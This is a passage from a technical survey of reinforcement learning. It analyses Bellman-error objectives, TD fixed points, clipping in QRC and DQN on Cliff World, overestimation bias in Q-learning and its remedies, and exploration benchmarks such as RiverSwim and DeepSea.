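| 0.7 | 1.31 | 0.98 |
| 0.71 | 3.68 | 0.98 |
| 0.711 | 10.5 | 0.98 |

As $p$ approaches about 0.7114, the fixed point grows without limit. (Kolter's text gives the critical share as about 0.715, but his formula gives 0.711 for these numbers.) The fixed point solves a linear equation in $w$, and at the critical share the coefficient of $w$ is zero. Just below that share, the coefficient is so small that the slight misfit of the features moves the solution a long way.

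Below the critical share, TD with a small enough stepsize converges to these values, although very slowly near the critical share. Above it, TD diverges, while gradient TD methods still converge to the same fixed point, which can be just as bad. At $p = 0.712$, the fixed point is about −5.3. Guaranteed convergence therefore doesn't ensure accuracy. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* concludes that TD's solution can be arbitrarily poor whenever there is any representation error. If $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero, $w = 1$ solves the equation for every $p$.

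Kolter proposed reweighting the samples until they satisfy a condition under which the error is bounded again, which keeps the data away from the critical share. Minimizing the squared Bellman error also works well in this example, although it was by far the worst choice in the pair A and B. An experimenter who tested only one of these problems would rank the methods wrongly.

### Does a small Bellman error mean accurate values?

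In large environments, researchers would like to use the Bellman error to judge how accurate a network's values are. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, argue that this is unreliable even without any double-sampling bias. If $e(s)$ is the estimate minus the true value, the size of the Bellman error is

$$|\Delta(s)| = \big|\,e(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[e(s') \mid s]\,\big|$$

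Value errors in the same direction mostly cancel in the Bellman error. At a discount of 0.99, estimates that are all 1 too high have a Bellman error of only 0.01. If each estimate is 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the average absolute Bellman error is about 1. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, at this discount, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 under the target policy is compatible with an average absolute value error from about 0.5 to 100. The ratio can also vary within one problem. For the pair A and B, the average absolute value error equals the average absolute Bellman error at $w = 0$ and is 49 times as large at $w = -0.876$.

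Missing data cause a second failure. Suppose all rewards are 0 and the data contain only a transition from one state to another, and nothing after it. With a discount of 0.99, estimates of 99 for the first state and 100 for the second satisfy the Bellman equation for that transition, although both true values are 0. An algorithm that minimizes the Bellman error can adjust the second estimate to match the first, and the data contain nothing to correct it.

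Fujimoto and colleagues compared two algorithms on five simulated robots with deterministic movements, where the TD error equals the Bellman error. One minimized the squared Bellman error directly, and the other, fitted Q-evaluation, used a target network. On data from a slightly noisy version of the target policy for the Humanoid robot, direct minimization reached a squared Bellman error of 0.53, but its values were off by 69% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a squared Bellman error of 138, but its values were off by only 3%. It was more accurate than direct minimization on every off-policy dataset.

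Their results also partly support using the Bellman error. On data from the target policy, among networks trained by the same algorithm, those with lower Bellman error also had lower value error, probably because such networks tend to be wrong in similar ways. Minimizing the Bellman error directly also gave fairly accurate values on this data. The Bellman error can therefore be a usable on-policy training objective and still be a poor way to compare different algorithms.

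Bad values can also lead to bad behavior. *An Experimental Comparison Between Temporal Difference and Residual Gradient* (Yin, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes neural networks trained on a small deterministic grid with a goal and several traps, using every action in every nonterminal state as data. Across 80 random initializations, directly minimizing the squared Bellman error produced a bad policy 38 times, and TD never did. In one failed run the loss was around $10^{-9}$, lower than the $10^{-5}$ of a successful TD run.

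The failed network had given nearly every state a value of −0.2. Each step costs 0.01 and the discount is 0.95, so $-0.01 + 0.95 \times (-0.2) = -0.2$, and the Bellman equation holds between these states. Reaching the goal earns 1, which should have ruled this solution out. But the network also estimated a value of −1.26 for the goal state, where the episode is over and the correct value is 0. With that estimate, $1 + 0.95 \times (-1.26)$ is again about −0.2. No transition in the data starts at the goal, so this is the missing-data failure. Fixing terminal values at 0 would exclude the flat solution, so the 38 failures reflect a gap in the setup more than the behavior of Bellman errors computed over a complete problem.

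In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023), Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues defend using the Bellman error to choose the best of several trained networks from recorded data alone. They argue that earlier attempts failed partly because researchers measured squared TD errors, which include the variance of the targets. Their method trains a second network to predict the average target for each state and action, then compares its predictions with the original network's estimates on held-out data. In state X above, the second network would learn an average target of ½, so the method would correctly give a Bellman error of zero. The method selected good policies on several tasks, including Atari games, while some competing methods did no better than chance on certain tasks.

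Zitovsky and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If every state-action pair makes up at least a share $\psi$ of the data, and the root of the mean squared Bellman error is $\epsilon$, then the root of the value error is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\psi}\,(1-\gamma)}$$

The true values here are those of the best policy. With 100 equally common state-action pairs and a discount of 0.99, the limit is $1{,}000\,\epsilon$. An algorithm may well get $\epsilon$ small enough on a diagnostic MDP for this limit to be useful, although the experimenter can compute the value error directly in that case. In an Atari game, most state-action pairs never appear in the data, so $\psi$ is zero and the formula gives no limit. The evidence for the method on Atari is therefore experimental, and it doesn't contradict what Fujimoto and colleagues proved about missing data.

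The guarantee is weaker still when an agent acts on the estimated values. The return it loses by doing so is at most $2\epsilon/(\psi(1-\gamma)^2)$, which is two million times $\epsilon$ in the same example. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) notes that most research on minimizing Bellman errors concerns the values of a fixed policy, and that there has been little theoretical study of the version with a maximum over actions, which an agent needs to find the best policy.

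## Cliff World with a penalty of 1,000: squared errors put to the test

The comparisons of Bellman errors on HardAlias-2 and similar problems used fixed features and a fixed policy. In Cliff World, the agent chooses its own actions and a neural network learns the features, so the experiment tests whether squared errors also do harm in a complete learning system.

### The 20-state grid

Patterson, Liao and White shrank the textbook cliff grid to 20 states and raised the penalty for a fall from 100 to 1,000. The other rules are the same, except that an agent also returns to the start if it hasn't reached the goal after 500 steps. It makes no learning update for that jump, so the time limit doesn't distort the targets. The discount is 0.99.

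The paper doesn't specify the shape of the grid. Four rows and five columns fit if the count includes the cliff cells, as Gymnasium's count of 48 does for the textbook grid. (Four rows and six columns would also give 20 states if the count left the cliff out, and the start would then be worth about one point less.) On the grid with five columns, three cliff cells lie between the start and the goal, and the shortest route takes six steps. The value of the start is therefore

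$$-(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^5) \approx -5.85$$

Stepping off the cliff from there is worth $-1000 + 0.99 \times (-5.85) \approx -1005.8$. The optimal action values in three of the cells show the contrast:

| Cell | Up | Right | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −5.85 | −1005.8 | −6.79 | −6.79 |
| Last cell above the cliff | −3.94 | −1.99 | −1005.8 | −3.94 |
| Cell above the goal | −2.97 | −1.99 | −1 | −2.97 |

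### Why the order of the actions is enough

Patterson, Liao and White argue that an agent only has to learn that stepping off the cliff is worse than moving towards the goal, not how much worse. At the start, any estimate below −5.85 for stepping off leads to the same greedy choice, and Q-learning's maximum never passes that estimate on to other cells. Minimising a squared error still trains the network to predict the −1005.8 accurately. They expect this to use up the network's limited capacity, so that it ranks other actions wrongly.

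Those other actions differ by only one or two points. In the cell above the goal, moving down is worth 0.99 more than bumping into the wall. One cell to the left, moving down leads off the cliff and is worth −1005.8. Because the two estimates for moving down share weights, learning the large negative value can also lower the estimate for stepping into the goal. If that estimate drops by 1 point, or 0.1% of the penalty, the greedy agent stops stepping into the goal.

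The imbalance is largest at the beginning. If all estimates are zero, a fall produces a TD error of −1,000 and an ordinary step produces −1. The ratio of their losses is 1,000,000 to 1 with the squared error and 1,999 to 1 with the Huber function at a threshold of 1. But a gradient step depends on the slope of the loss, and the ratio of the slopes is 1,000 to 1 for the squared error and 1 to 1 for the Huber function. With the Huber function, the larger error from a fall therefore doesn't increase its effect on the weights.

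### QRC and QRC-Huber

Ghiassian, Patterson and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections*, extended TDRC to neural networks and to choosing actions. They call the result QRC, or Q-learning with regularized corrections. The network has two sets of outputs on top of the same hidden layers. One estimates the action values, and the other predicts the TD error of each action. If $x$ is the output of the last hidden layer in state $s$, and $h_a$ holds the second set's weights for action $a$, QRC processes a transition from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

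1. It computes the TD error as in Q-learning, $\delta = r + \gamma \max_b Q_w(s',b) - Q_w(s,a)$.
2. It predicts that error from the features, $\hat\delta = h_a^\top x$.
3. It improves the prediction and shrinks its weights, $h_a \leftarrow h_a + \alpha(\delta - \hat\delta)\,x - \alpha\beta h_a$.
4. It updates the values, where $b^*$ is the action with the highest estimate in $s'$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\big(\delta\,\nabla_w Q_w(s,a) - \gamma\,\hat\delta\,\nabla_w Q_w(s',b^*)\big)$$

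The first term in step 4 is ordinary Q-learning with an unclipped error. The second is the correction, which accounts for the effect of the weights on the target. Step 3 doesn't update the hidden layers, so predicting errors doesn't interfere with learning values. All the experiments with QRC on Cliff World used $\beta = 1$.

QRC-Huber differs from QRC only in step 4, where it clips $\hat\delta$ to $[-\tau, \tau]$ but leaves $\delta$ unclipped. A fall with an error of −1,000 therefore changes its own estimate by just as much in QRC-Huber as in QRC, so the argument that squared errors waste capacity seems to apply to both.

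### Clipping in DQN and the Huber Bellman error

DQN clips $\delta$ itself. Many implementers describe this as minimizing a Huber loss, but Patterson, Liao and White argue that the update does not follow the gradient of any known objective, because it treats the target as fixed and the target network changes the objective over time. They say the fixed point of DQN's update is an open question.

Their other objection is that DQN applies the Huber function before averaging, but this order makes no difference on Cliff World. Moves and rewards there are deterministic, so the TD error of an action always equals its Bellman error. The true values make every TD error zero, so they are a fixed point of DQN's update on this problem if the network can represent them.

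The algorithms do differ in how they respond to a fall. Suppose the TD error is −1,000 and every action has its own table entry. If the error stayed at −1,000, the prediction in QRC would settle at −500, because $\beta = 1$ halves it. With that prediction and a threshold of 1, one update changes two estimates:

| Update rule | Estimate for stepping off | Best action at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, squared error | $-1000\alpha$ | 0 |
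| DQN, clipped error | $-\alpha$ | 0 |
| QRC | $-1000\alpha$ | $+495\alpha$ |
| QRC-Huber | $-1000\alpha$ | $+0.99\alpha$ |
| Full gradient of the Huber Bellman error | $-\alpha$ | $+0.99\alpha$ |

Patterson, Liao and White also tried a control algorithm based on the full gradient. On their benchmark problems it often did only slightly better than random behavior. They suspect this is because the network needs good predictions of the error to learn useful features, but also needs useful features to predict the error. QRC-Huber avoids this problem by using the sampled TD error directly, which drops a term from the gradient. That term averages to zero for a squared error with linear features and the best possible prediction, but generally not with clipping, so QRC-Huber does not follow the exact gradient of a Huber Bellman error either.

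### The experiment

Patterson, Liao and White compared QRC-Huber with QRC, DQN and SBEED on Cliff World and four standard control problems. SBEED, which Bo Dai and colleagues published in 2018, also uses a second learned function to avoid the double-sampling problem. The version in this comparison chose actions with mellowmax, a smooth substitute for the maximum, instead of training a separate policy network.

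On Cliff World, every network had two hidden layers of 32 units. The agents explored with $\epsilon = 0.1$, stored their last 4,000 transitions and learned from 32 of them at every step. The researchers chose the best settings for each algorithm and problem, then compared 100 runs. Some algorithms had far more settings to choose from than others. The score was the average return over the last quarter of training.

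They published the results as plots of the distribution over runs and described them in words:

| Algorithm | Result on Cliff World |
|---|---|
| QRC-Huber | High returns, with little variation between runs |
| QRC | Poor performance |
| DQN | Apparently no large deficit with its best settings, but rare failing runs at some stepsizes |
| SBEED | Below the best algorithms, with a long tail of bad runs |

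The entry for DQN is partly an inference. Patterson, Liao and White report that DQN's average was far worse than QRC-Huber's on four of the five problems, because its runs fell into two groups or had a long tail of failures. Their examples include every problem except Cliff World, so Cliff World is presumably the exception. The failing runs come from Patterson's doctoral thesis, which plots the results for every stepsize.

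A few bad runs can dominate an average. An agent that walks off the cliff at every step loses 500,000 points in one episode, so if one run in 100 does this, the average return falls by about 5,000.

The score also doesn't measure the accuracy of the values. As on the textbook grid, accurate Q-learning values lead the agent along the edge, where exploration sometimes makes it fall. On the five-column grid with 10% random actions, that route averages a return of about −116, compared with about −40 for the route one row higher. Running the greedy policy without exploration, where the best possible return is −6, would be a better test of the values.

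The descriptions of the setup disagree in several places. One part of the paper's appendix gives 100,000 training steps for every problem except Lunar Lander, while another gives 50,000 for Cliff World. The paper gives QRC-Huber's threshold as 1 on every problem except Mountain Car, and the thesis gives it as 1 on every problem, so the two agree about Cliff World.

The disagreement about DQN's threshold matters more. DQN could have a different threshold from QRC-Huber according to the main text, but according to the appendix it used the same one for simplicity, because tuning it hadn't changed the conclusions. With a large enough threshold, DQN's error is a squared error, so its result on Cliff World is evidence for clipping only if the threshold was small.

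The main text also describes DQN and SBEED as using target networks, but the appendix mentions a choice to exclude them. This probably had little effect on Cliff World, where all the algorithms did best without target networks.

### Can different fixed points explain the result?

Patterson, Liao and White attribute QRC's failure to its squared error. When discussing target networks, they describe Cliff World as showing "differences in fixed-points, rather than differences during learning". These two claims are hard to reconcile with their theorem that the squared and Huber projected errors have the same fixed point.

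The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, but a related argument does. If the average Q-learning update on a given set of data is zero at some weights, the features cannot predict the TD errors there, so step 3 drives the second set of weights to zero. The correction is then zero with or without clipping, so any such point is a fixed point of both QRC and QRC-Huber. A network may have many fixed points, and there may be others where a nonzero correction balances the remaining errors. The two algorithms could end up at different fixed points, depending on the path each took during learning.

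Limited capacity is also an unlikely cause, if that means the network is too small to store the right answer. The paper doesn't specify the network's input. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) describes its own cliff grid as two-dimensional with few observed variables, which suggests that the input consists of two coordinates. If instead each cell has its own input, 32 units per layer are clearly enough for 20 cells.

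The network can also represent the exact value of every action in every cell when its input is the cell's coordinates. Five times the row plus the column gives each cell a number from 0 to 19. Each unit in the first hidden layer can output zero up to a chosen cell number and rise linearly after it. Nineteen of these units and a constant can produce any list of 20 values. The second layer can pass their outputs on unchanged, and each action has its own output weights to combine them into its 20 values.

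The squared, absolute and Huber Bellman errors therefore share the same best solution, but training may still fail to find it. A network with random initial weights may barely distinguish neighboring cells, so the conflict between a value of −1005.8 and one of −1 can be severe early in training, even if it disappears later.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing DQN with DeepQ, the same algorithm with a squared error, in 250 runs of 200,000 steps on a cliff grid. DeepQ appeared reliable on the grid when they tuned it for each problem separately, but did worse there than a random policy when they had to choose one setting for six problems. The position of a fixed point doesn't depend on the stepsize, so a bad fixed point should have hurt DeepQ even after tuning. The result suggests that the squared error makes the algorithm harder to tune but doesn't prevent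 it from learning the task.

Their grid differed from the 20-state version in at least one way: it cut episodes off after 50 steps. They don't state the penalty, and the task would have been much milder with the textbook's 100. Clipping did not win overall, since Patterson, Neumann and colleagues ranked DeepQ above DQN across the six problems.

### How a large correction could disrupt learning

QRC did poorly on Cliff World even with the best of six stepsizes, whereas DeepQ could do well on a similar grid. Both use the unclipped TD error, but only QRC adds a correction, so the correction is a more plausible cause of QRC's poor performance than the squared error alone.

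After a fall, the next state is the start. The TD error is large and negative, so the prediction $\hat\delta$ becomes negative too. Because of the minus sign in step 4, the correction then raises the estimate for the best action at the start, which brings the TD error closer to zero.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose every action has its own entry, all estimates begin at zero, and the learner repeats only the update for one fall, with very small steps. QRC settles at −671 for the fall and +332 for the best action at the start. These estimates satisfy the Bellman equation for the fall, because $-1000 + 0.99 \times 332 \approx -671$, but the +332 is wrong because no state in Cliff World has a positive value. QRC-Huber settles at −993 and +7, much closer to the true values.

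In a full run, other updates would pull the start's estimate back down, but this could take a long time. Suppose the estimate for the start has risen to 332. The cell above it can then get a high value for moving down, back to the start. If the two cells use each other's estimates as targets, a step between them produces a TD error of only about −4, since $-1 + 0.99 \times 332 \approx 328$. Meanwhile, the agent may walk back and forth until the time limit. The replay buffer worsens the problem by returning each fall about 32 times on average before discarding it.

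This explanation fits other findings. In the thesis, Patterson multiplied the rewards in a five-state random walk by factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and found that larger rewards narrowed the range of $\beta$ for which TDRC did as well as TD. The range shrank appreciably only when the rewards were extremely large compared with the initial estimates, as a penalty of 1,000 is when the estimates are near zero. QRC and QRC-Huber also performed more similarly on the MinAtar games, where no reward exceeds 1, than in Cliff World.

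Adam, the optimizer all the algorithms used, is another possible explanation, though there is evidence against it. Adam divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so a fall can shrink the updates that follow it. But QRC-Huber's unclipped error should cause the same problem, and Patterson, Liao and White reached much the same conclusions with plain gradient descent, which doesn't rescale its steps.

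None of this proves that the correction caused QRC's failure. The calculation leaves out shared weights and ordinary transitions, and a network's estimate might never come close to +332.

### Runs that would separate the causes

The easiest check is to record the estimated value of the best action in the start state throughout training. Its true value is −5.85, and no action can be worth more than −1. If QRC's estimate jumps above −1 after falls and QRC-Huber's doesn't, the correction is probably responsible. If QRC's estimates for the start state stay reasonable but it ranks the actions near the goal wrongly, interference from the large penalty is the more likely cause.

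Further runs could change one part of QRC at a time:

| Change | If QRC has a worse fixed point | If the correction disrupts learning |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a network already fitted closely to the exact values | QRC moves away from them | QRC stays near them |
| Remove the correction and leave the TD error unclipped | Little improvement | Clear improvement |
| Raise $\beta$ from 1 to about 140 | Little improvement | Clear improvement |
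| Give every action its own table entry | QRC learns the correct values without trouble | Estimates for the start still rise too far early on |
| Train ten times longer, with shrinking stepsizes | The gap to QRC-Huber remains | The gap shrinks |

The value of 140 comes from the calculation above, where that much regularization limits the estimate for the start state to about +7, as clipping does. Removing the correction is the most informative change because it leaves ordinary Q-learning with a squared error. If this version also fails, the correction cannot be the only cause. The experimenter could then also clip the TD error, on the same grid and without a target network, to test whether the size of the main update causes the failure.

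Two other experiments would be less informative. If the penalty were reduced from 1,000 to 10, stepping off the cliff would still be the worst action in every cell next to it, so the agent's task would stay the same. But the change would shrink both the correction and the interference between neighboring cells, and either could explain an improvement. Widening the network adds capacity but also changes how strongly an update in one cell affects the others, so a better score wouldn't show that 32 units were too few to represent the values.

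## Test cases for noisy estimates and for poor exploration

Unlike Cliff World, many problems have noisy rewards. The maximum in Q-learning's target can then make it overestimate values, even if every action has its own table entry.

### Why the largest estimate is too high

Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and the agent has tried each one once, getting +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is correct on average. But the larger estimate is −1 only if both are −1, so it equals +1 three times out of four and averages +½.

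The same happens with any unbiased estimates $X_i$ of the values of several actions:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i X_i\big] \ge \max_i \mathbb{E}[X_i]$$

The estimate for the best action is correct on average, and the largest estimate is never lower than that, so the largest estimate tends to be too high. The average error grows with the noise and with the number of actions. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces figures by James Smith and Robert Winkler for actions with equal true values and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of two estimates is too high by 0.56 on average, the largest of three by 0.85 and the largest of ten by 1.54.

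### Sutton and Barto's Example 6.7

Example 6.7 in Sutton and Barto's textbook shows how this bias can lead to a wrong decision. The agent starts in state A. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also earns 0 but leads to state B, which has many actions. Each ends the episode with a random reward with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. The expected return from going left is therefore −0.1, so going right is better.

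Suppose B has ten actions and the agent has tried each one once. If it uses the rewards as its estimates, the largest estimate is $1.54 - 0.1 = 1.44$ on average, so left looks much better than right. After $n$ tries of each action, the average of the largest estimate is $-0.1 + 1.54/\sqrt{n}$. This stays above zero until $n$ reaches about 237, which takes about 2,370 visits to B.

In the textbook's experiment, all estimates start at 0 and the stepsize is 0.1, so trying each action once gives a largest estimate of only about 0.144. That is still enough to mislead the agent, because the estimate for right is always 0 and the greedy choice is left whenever the estimate for left is positive.

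The starting values add to the problem. An action in B that the agent hasn't tried keeps its estimate of 0, so the largest estimate there cannot be negative until the agent has tried every action. With 100 actions, that takes at least 100 visits. A version of B with a single action would be a useful control, since it keeps the noise but removes the choice among actions.

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the best agent goes left 5% of the time. Over 10,000 runs, Q-learning at first chose left much more often than right, and in the long run it still chose left about 5 percentage points too often. If left has the higher estimate in a share $p$ of episodes, the agent goes left with probability $0.05 + 0.9p$, so an excess of 5 points means that $p$ is about 5.6%. A constant stepsize can cause some of this excess even without bias, because an estimate that is correct on average still fluctuates and sometimes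 rises above 0. Recording the average estimate for left as well as the agent's choices can separate the two causes.

### Double Q-learning and its opposite error

The bias arises because the same noisy samples determine both which action looks best and how good it looks. In 2010, van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed keeping two tables, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and learning each from different samples. At every step the algorithm picks one table at random. If it picks the first, the update is

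$$Q_1(s,a) \leftarrow Q_1(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s', \arg\max_b Q_1(s',b)\big) - Q_1(s,a)\Big)$$

Otherwise the tables swap roles. The first table selects the action and the second evaluates it. A lucky reward can make an action look best in $Q_1$, but it doesn't affect that action's estimate in $Q_2$. The agent can use the sum of both tables to decide how to act. Double DQN applies the same idea to neural networks.

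In the textbook's experiment, the bias barely affected Double Q-learning. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) repeated the comparison and found that Double Q-learning settled slightly above the 5% line. The paper attributes this to a remaining positive bias, but fluctuating estimates could produce the same result.

Example 6.7 favors Double Q-learning because all the actions in B are equally good, so it doesn't matter which one the first table selects. Van Hasselt proved that if both tables are unbiased, the double estimate is never too high on average, and that it is too low whenever the first table might select an inferior action. The following table gives the average error for two actions with unit noise, each tried twice. The single estimate averages both of an action's rewards, while the double estimate uses one to select an action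 and the other to evaluate it.

| Difference in true value | Single estimate | Double estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.08 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

When the actions differ in value by 1, the double estimate has three times the error of the single estimate. Tests that use only equally good actions won't reveal this.

### Errors that feed back into themselves

In Example 6.7, the episode ends right after B, so an overestimate there passes back only one step. In a state that leads back to itself, errors accumulate. Van Hasselt tested this with roulette. The player can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of about 5 cents, or leave the table for a reward of zero. After every bet the player can bet again, and the discount is 0.95. After 100,000 updates of every action with a stepsize of $1/n$, Q-learning valued each bet at between \$22.63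 and \$22.67. Double Q-learning converged much faster and did not underestimate significantly.

The stepsize contributed to these values. When all bets are overestimated by the same amount, each update removes only a fraction $0.05/n$ of the error, so more than half of an early error would remain after 100,000 updates, even without further noise. With a stepsize of $1/n^{0.8}$, about a tenth would remain. Q-learning did better with that stepsize, but its estimates for the bets were still around \$9.60.

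Double Q-learning can badly underestimate values on a similar problem. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used one state with 40 actions, whose rewards all have mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The discount was again 0.95. The true value is 0, although one sentence in the paper gives it as 20. After 10,000 steps, the largest estimate averaged +32.84 for Q-learning and −40.23 for Double Q-learning.

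Equally good actions shouldn't cause underestimation if both tables are unbiased. But in this test the agent chose which actions to try, whereas in roulette every action got the same number of updates. The exploration rate fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives only about 200 random actions in 10,000 steps, or 2.5 for each entry in the two tables. An action whose first rewards happen to be low can therefore keep its low estimate for a long time. This is probably why Double Q-learning underestimated here. An average error of −2 per update would be enough to explain the result, because the discount multiplies a constant error by 20.

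Li and colleagues propose letting the first table select the best $K$ actions and the second take its highest estimate among them. With $K = 1$ this is Double Q-learning, and as $K$ grows the bias moves towards that of Q-learning. For 40 actions, the estimate was −2.35 at $K = 4$ and +3.93 at $K = 5$. The best $K$ was about 3 for 20 actions and 6 for 80. Choosing $K$ this way requires knowing the true value, which is available only on a test problem.

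### Later remedies on Example 6.7

In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) changed Example 6.7 so that underestimation could hurt too. They gave B eight actions and tested two versions, one with a positive average reward and one with a negative. (Their text gives these averages as ±1 and their plots as ±0.1. The smaller values are more plausible because the noise lies between −1 and 1, so with an average of 1 no reward could be negative.) When the average was negative, every algorithm learned to go right, and Double Q-learning did so fastest. When it was positive, Q-learning was the fastest to learn to go left, while Double Q-learning settled on the wrong policy.

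Maxmin Q-learning keeps $N$ tables, takes the lowest estimate for each action, and then takes the highest of these. If eight actions have the same true value and the estimates have independent errors uniformly distributed between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, the bias before discounting is $0.78\tau$ with one table, $0.13\tau$ with three and $-0.06\tau$ with four. Each table's errors also grow as tables are added, because the tables share the data.

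In *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors*, Lee and Lee (2023) added a different constant to the rewards of each table. They tested this on Example 6.7 with 8, 20 and 100 actions in B. With 8 actions, their agents reached the 5% line after about 180 episodes, when Double Q-learning was still above it.

But the constants also make the problem easier. Lee and Lee argue that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but this holds only if all policies take the same number of steps. Here, going left takes two steps and going right takes one, so with their constants of −1 and −2, the learned value of left converges to 2.1 below that of right instead of 0.1 below. When they made the average reward positive, left became the correct choice, and they switched to small positive constants, which favor left because it takes more steps. The results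 therefore don't show how well the method reduces overestimation by itself.

A harder test has noisy rewards on two sides. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, let the agent choose between a left state with a positive average reward and a right state with a negative one, each with several noisy actions. If the right side is noisier, Q-learning can overestimate it and choose it, while Double Q-learning can underestimate the left side and reject it, so both can fail on the same problem. They also proved that after $N$ tries of each of $k$ actions with noise $\sigma$, Q-learning overestimates by at least

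$$\frac{\gamma\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi \ln 2}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{N}}$$

This estimate is exact for two actions, but for ten actions with unit noise and one try each, it is 1.03, while the actual value is 1.54. Their algorithm estimates how much the returns of each action vary and relies more on Double Q-learning where they vary most. On a noisy grid, it had much smaller errors than either algorithm alone.

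An agent that overestimates the value of going left keeps going left and collects rewards that correct the estimate, but an agent that underestimates it avoids going left, so the error can last.

### RiverSwim, combination locks and DeepSea

Exploration problems keep an agent from the best rewards even when its estimates are accurate for everything it has tried. RiverSwim does this with a small reward close to the start. It has six states in a row, and the agent starts near the left end. Swimming left always succeeds, and at the left end it gives a reward of 0.005. Swimming right is against the current, and in a common version it moves the agent right 35% of the time, leaves it in place 60% and carries it back 5%. At the left end, swimming right succeeds 60% of the time. Choosing right at the right end gives a reward of 1.

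The average number of steps from the left end to the right end depends on how the agent acts:

| Behavior | Steps to reach the right end |
|---|---|
| Always right | 15 |
| Random | 735 |
| Prefers left, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | about 300 million |

An agent that has found the small reward first and learned to prefer moving left explores far worse than one that has learned nothing. Adding one more state would roughly triple the time random actions take and multiply the time the left-preferring agent takes by about 54.

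In RiverSwim, a wrong move only delays the agent, but in a combination lock it sends the agent to a dead end for the rest of the episode. The lock has $H$ steps with $A$ actions each, and only one action per step is correct. An agent that acts at random opens the lock with probability $A^{-H}$.

DeepSea adds a penalty for the correct action. The agent starts in the top left corner of an $N \times N$ grid, and each step takes it down one row and either left or right. Each move right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$, and moves left carry none. Moving right at all $N$ steps leads to a treasure worth 1, for a total of 0.99. Every other policy earns 0 or less. In the standard version, part of the bsuite collection of tests, the action that moves the agent right varies from cell to cell, so the agent can't succeed by learning to repeat the same action everywhere.

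With $N = 20$, random actions find the treasure with probability $2^{-20}$, or about once in a million episodes. Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration can do much worse. Until it finds the treasure, it can learn only that moving right brings a penalty, so it comes to prefer left. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, it then moves right only 5% of the time, and the chance of doing so 20 times in a row is about $10^{-26}$.

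### Learning time as the problem grows

A systematic agent would find the treasure quickly. DeepSea has $N(N+1)/2$ cells that the agent can reach, with two actions in each. An agent that uses every episode to try at least one new action in some cell needs at most $N(N+1)$ episodes to try everything:

| $N$ | Random actions, average episodes | Systematic search, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 30 |
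| 10 | 1,024 | 110 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 420 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 930 |

At $N = 5$, learning times don't distinguish systematic search from random actions, but the difference appears as $N$ grows. Doubling $N$ roughly quadruples the limit for systematic search, but it squares the time for random actions. On a plot of learning time against $N$ with a logarithmic time axis, exponential growth gives a straight line and polynomial growth gives a curve that flattens. With both axes logarithmic, polynomial growth gives a nearly straight line at large $N$, and its slope is the power of $N$.

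Runs that never succeed can distort this plot. If every run stops after 10,000 episodes, just under 1% of the random agents will find the treasure at $N = 20$, after about 5,000 episodes on average. At $N = 30$, almost none will, but those that do will also take about 5,000 on average. Leaving out the failed runs therefore flattens the curve and makes random search look efficient. It is safer to plot the share of runs that succeed within the limit, or to mark the learning time as longer than 10,000 episodes when most runs fail.

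An agent can also find the treasure once without having learned to reach it. As in Murphy's corridor, one-step Q-learning that updates during the episode passes a new reward back only one state per visit. The experimenter therefore has to decide in advance what counts as solving the problem, such as learning a greedy policy that reaches the treasure.

### ReversedQ on a two-way lock

Miskala-Dinç and Prins (2026), in *ReversedQ*, used a combination lock to find out why RandomizedQ, an algorithm with a proved guarantee, learns slowly. RandomizedQ keeps several randomized value estimates and explores by favoring the optimistic ones. ReversedQ changes it in three ways. It updates the steps of each episode from last to first, so a reward at the end can affect every earlier step at once. It uses new information immediately and drops the occasional resets of its estimates. It also starts its estimates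 at the largest possible reward for the remaining steps, instead of twice that amount.

Their main test was the Bidirectional Diabolical Combination Lock, with 5 actions and episodes of 5 steps. The first action leads to one of two locks, which give rewards of 0.25 and 1 when opened. A wrong action sends the agent to a sink, where it gets a small but safe reward of 0.025 per step. Even a correct action has a 2% chance of sending it there. If opening a lock takes four correct actions after the first move, random actions open the better one about once in 1,700 episodes.

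They also used a 20-state chain with a reward of 0.05 at the left end and 1 at the right, in which 10% of moves go the wrong way. Episodes there lasted 50 steps. The scores measure total reward during learning, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best possible one. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs on the lock and 5 on the chain:

| Algorithm | Lock | Chain |
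|---|---|---|
| RandomizedQ | 9.53 ± 11.04 | 21.76 ± 1.11 |
| With backward updates only | 21.55 ± 15.97 | 43.93 ± 1.94 |
| With lower initial values only | 47.36 ± 16.60 | 46.95 ± 3.41 |
| With faster updates and no resets only | 57.44 ± 1.32 | 20.67 ± 1.13 |
| ReversedQ | 78.78 ± 0.75 | 61.81 ± 2.23 |

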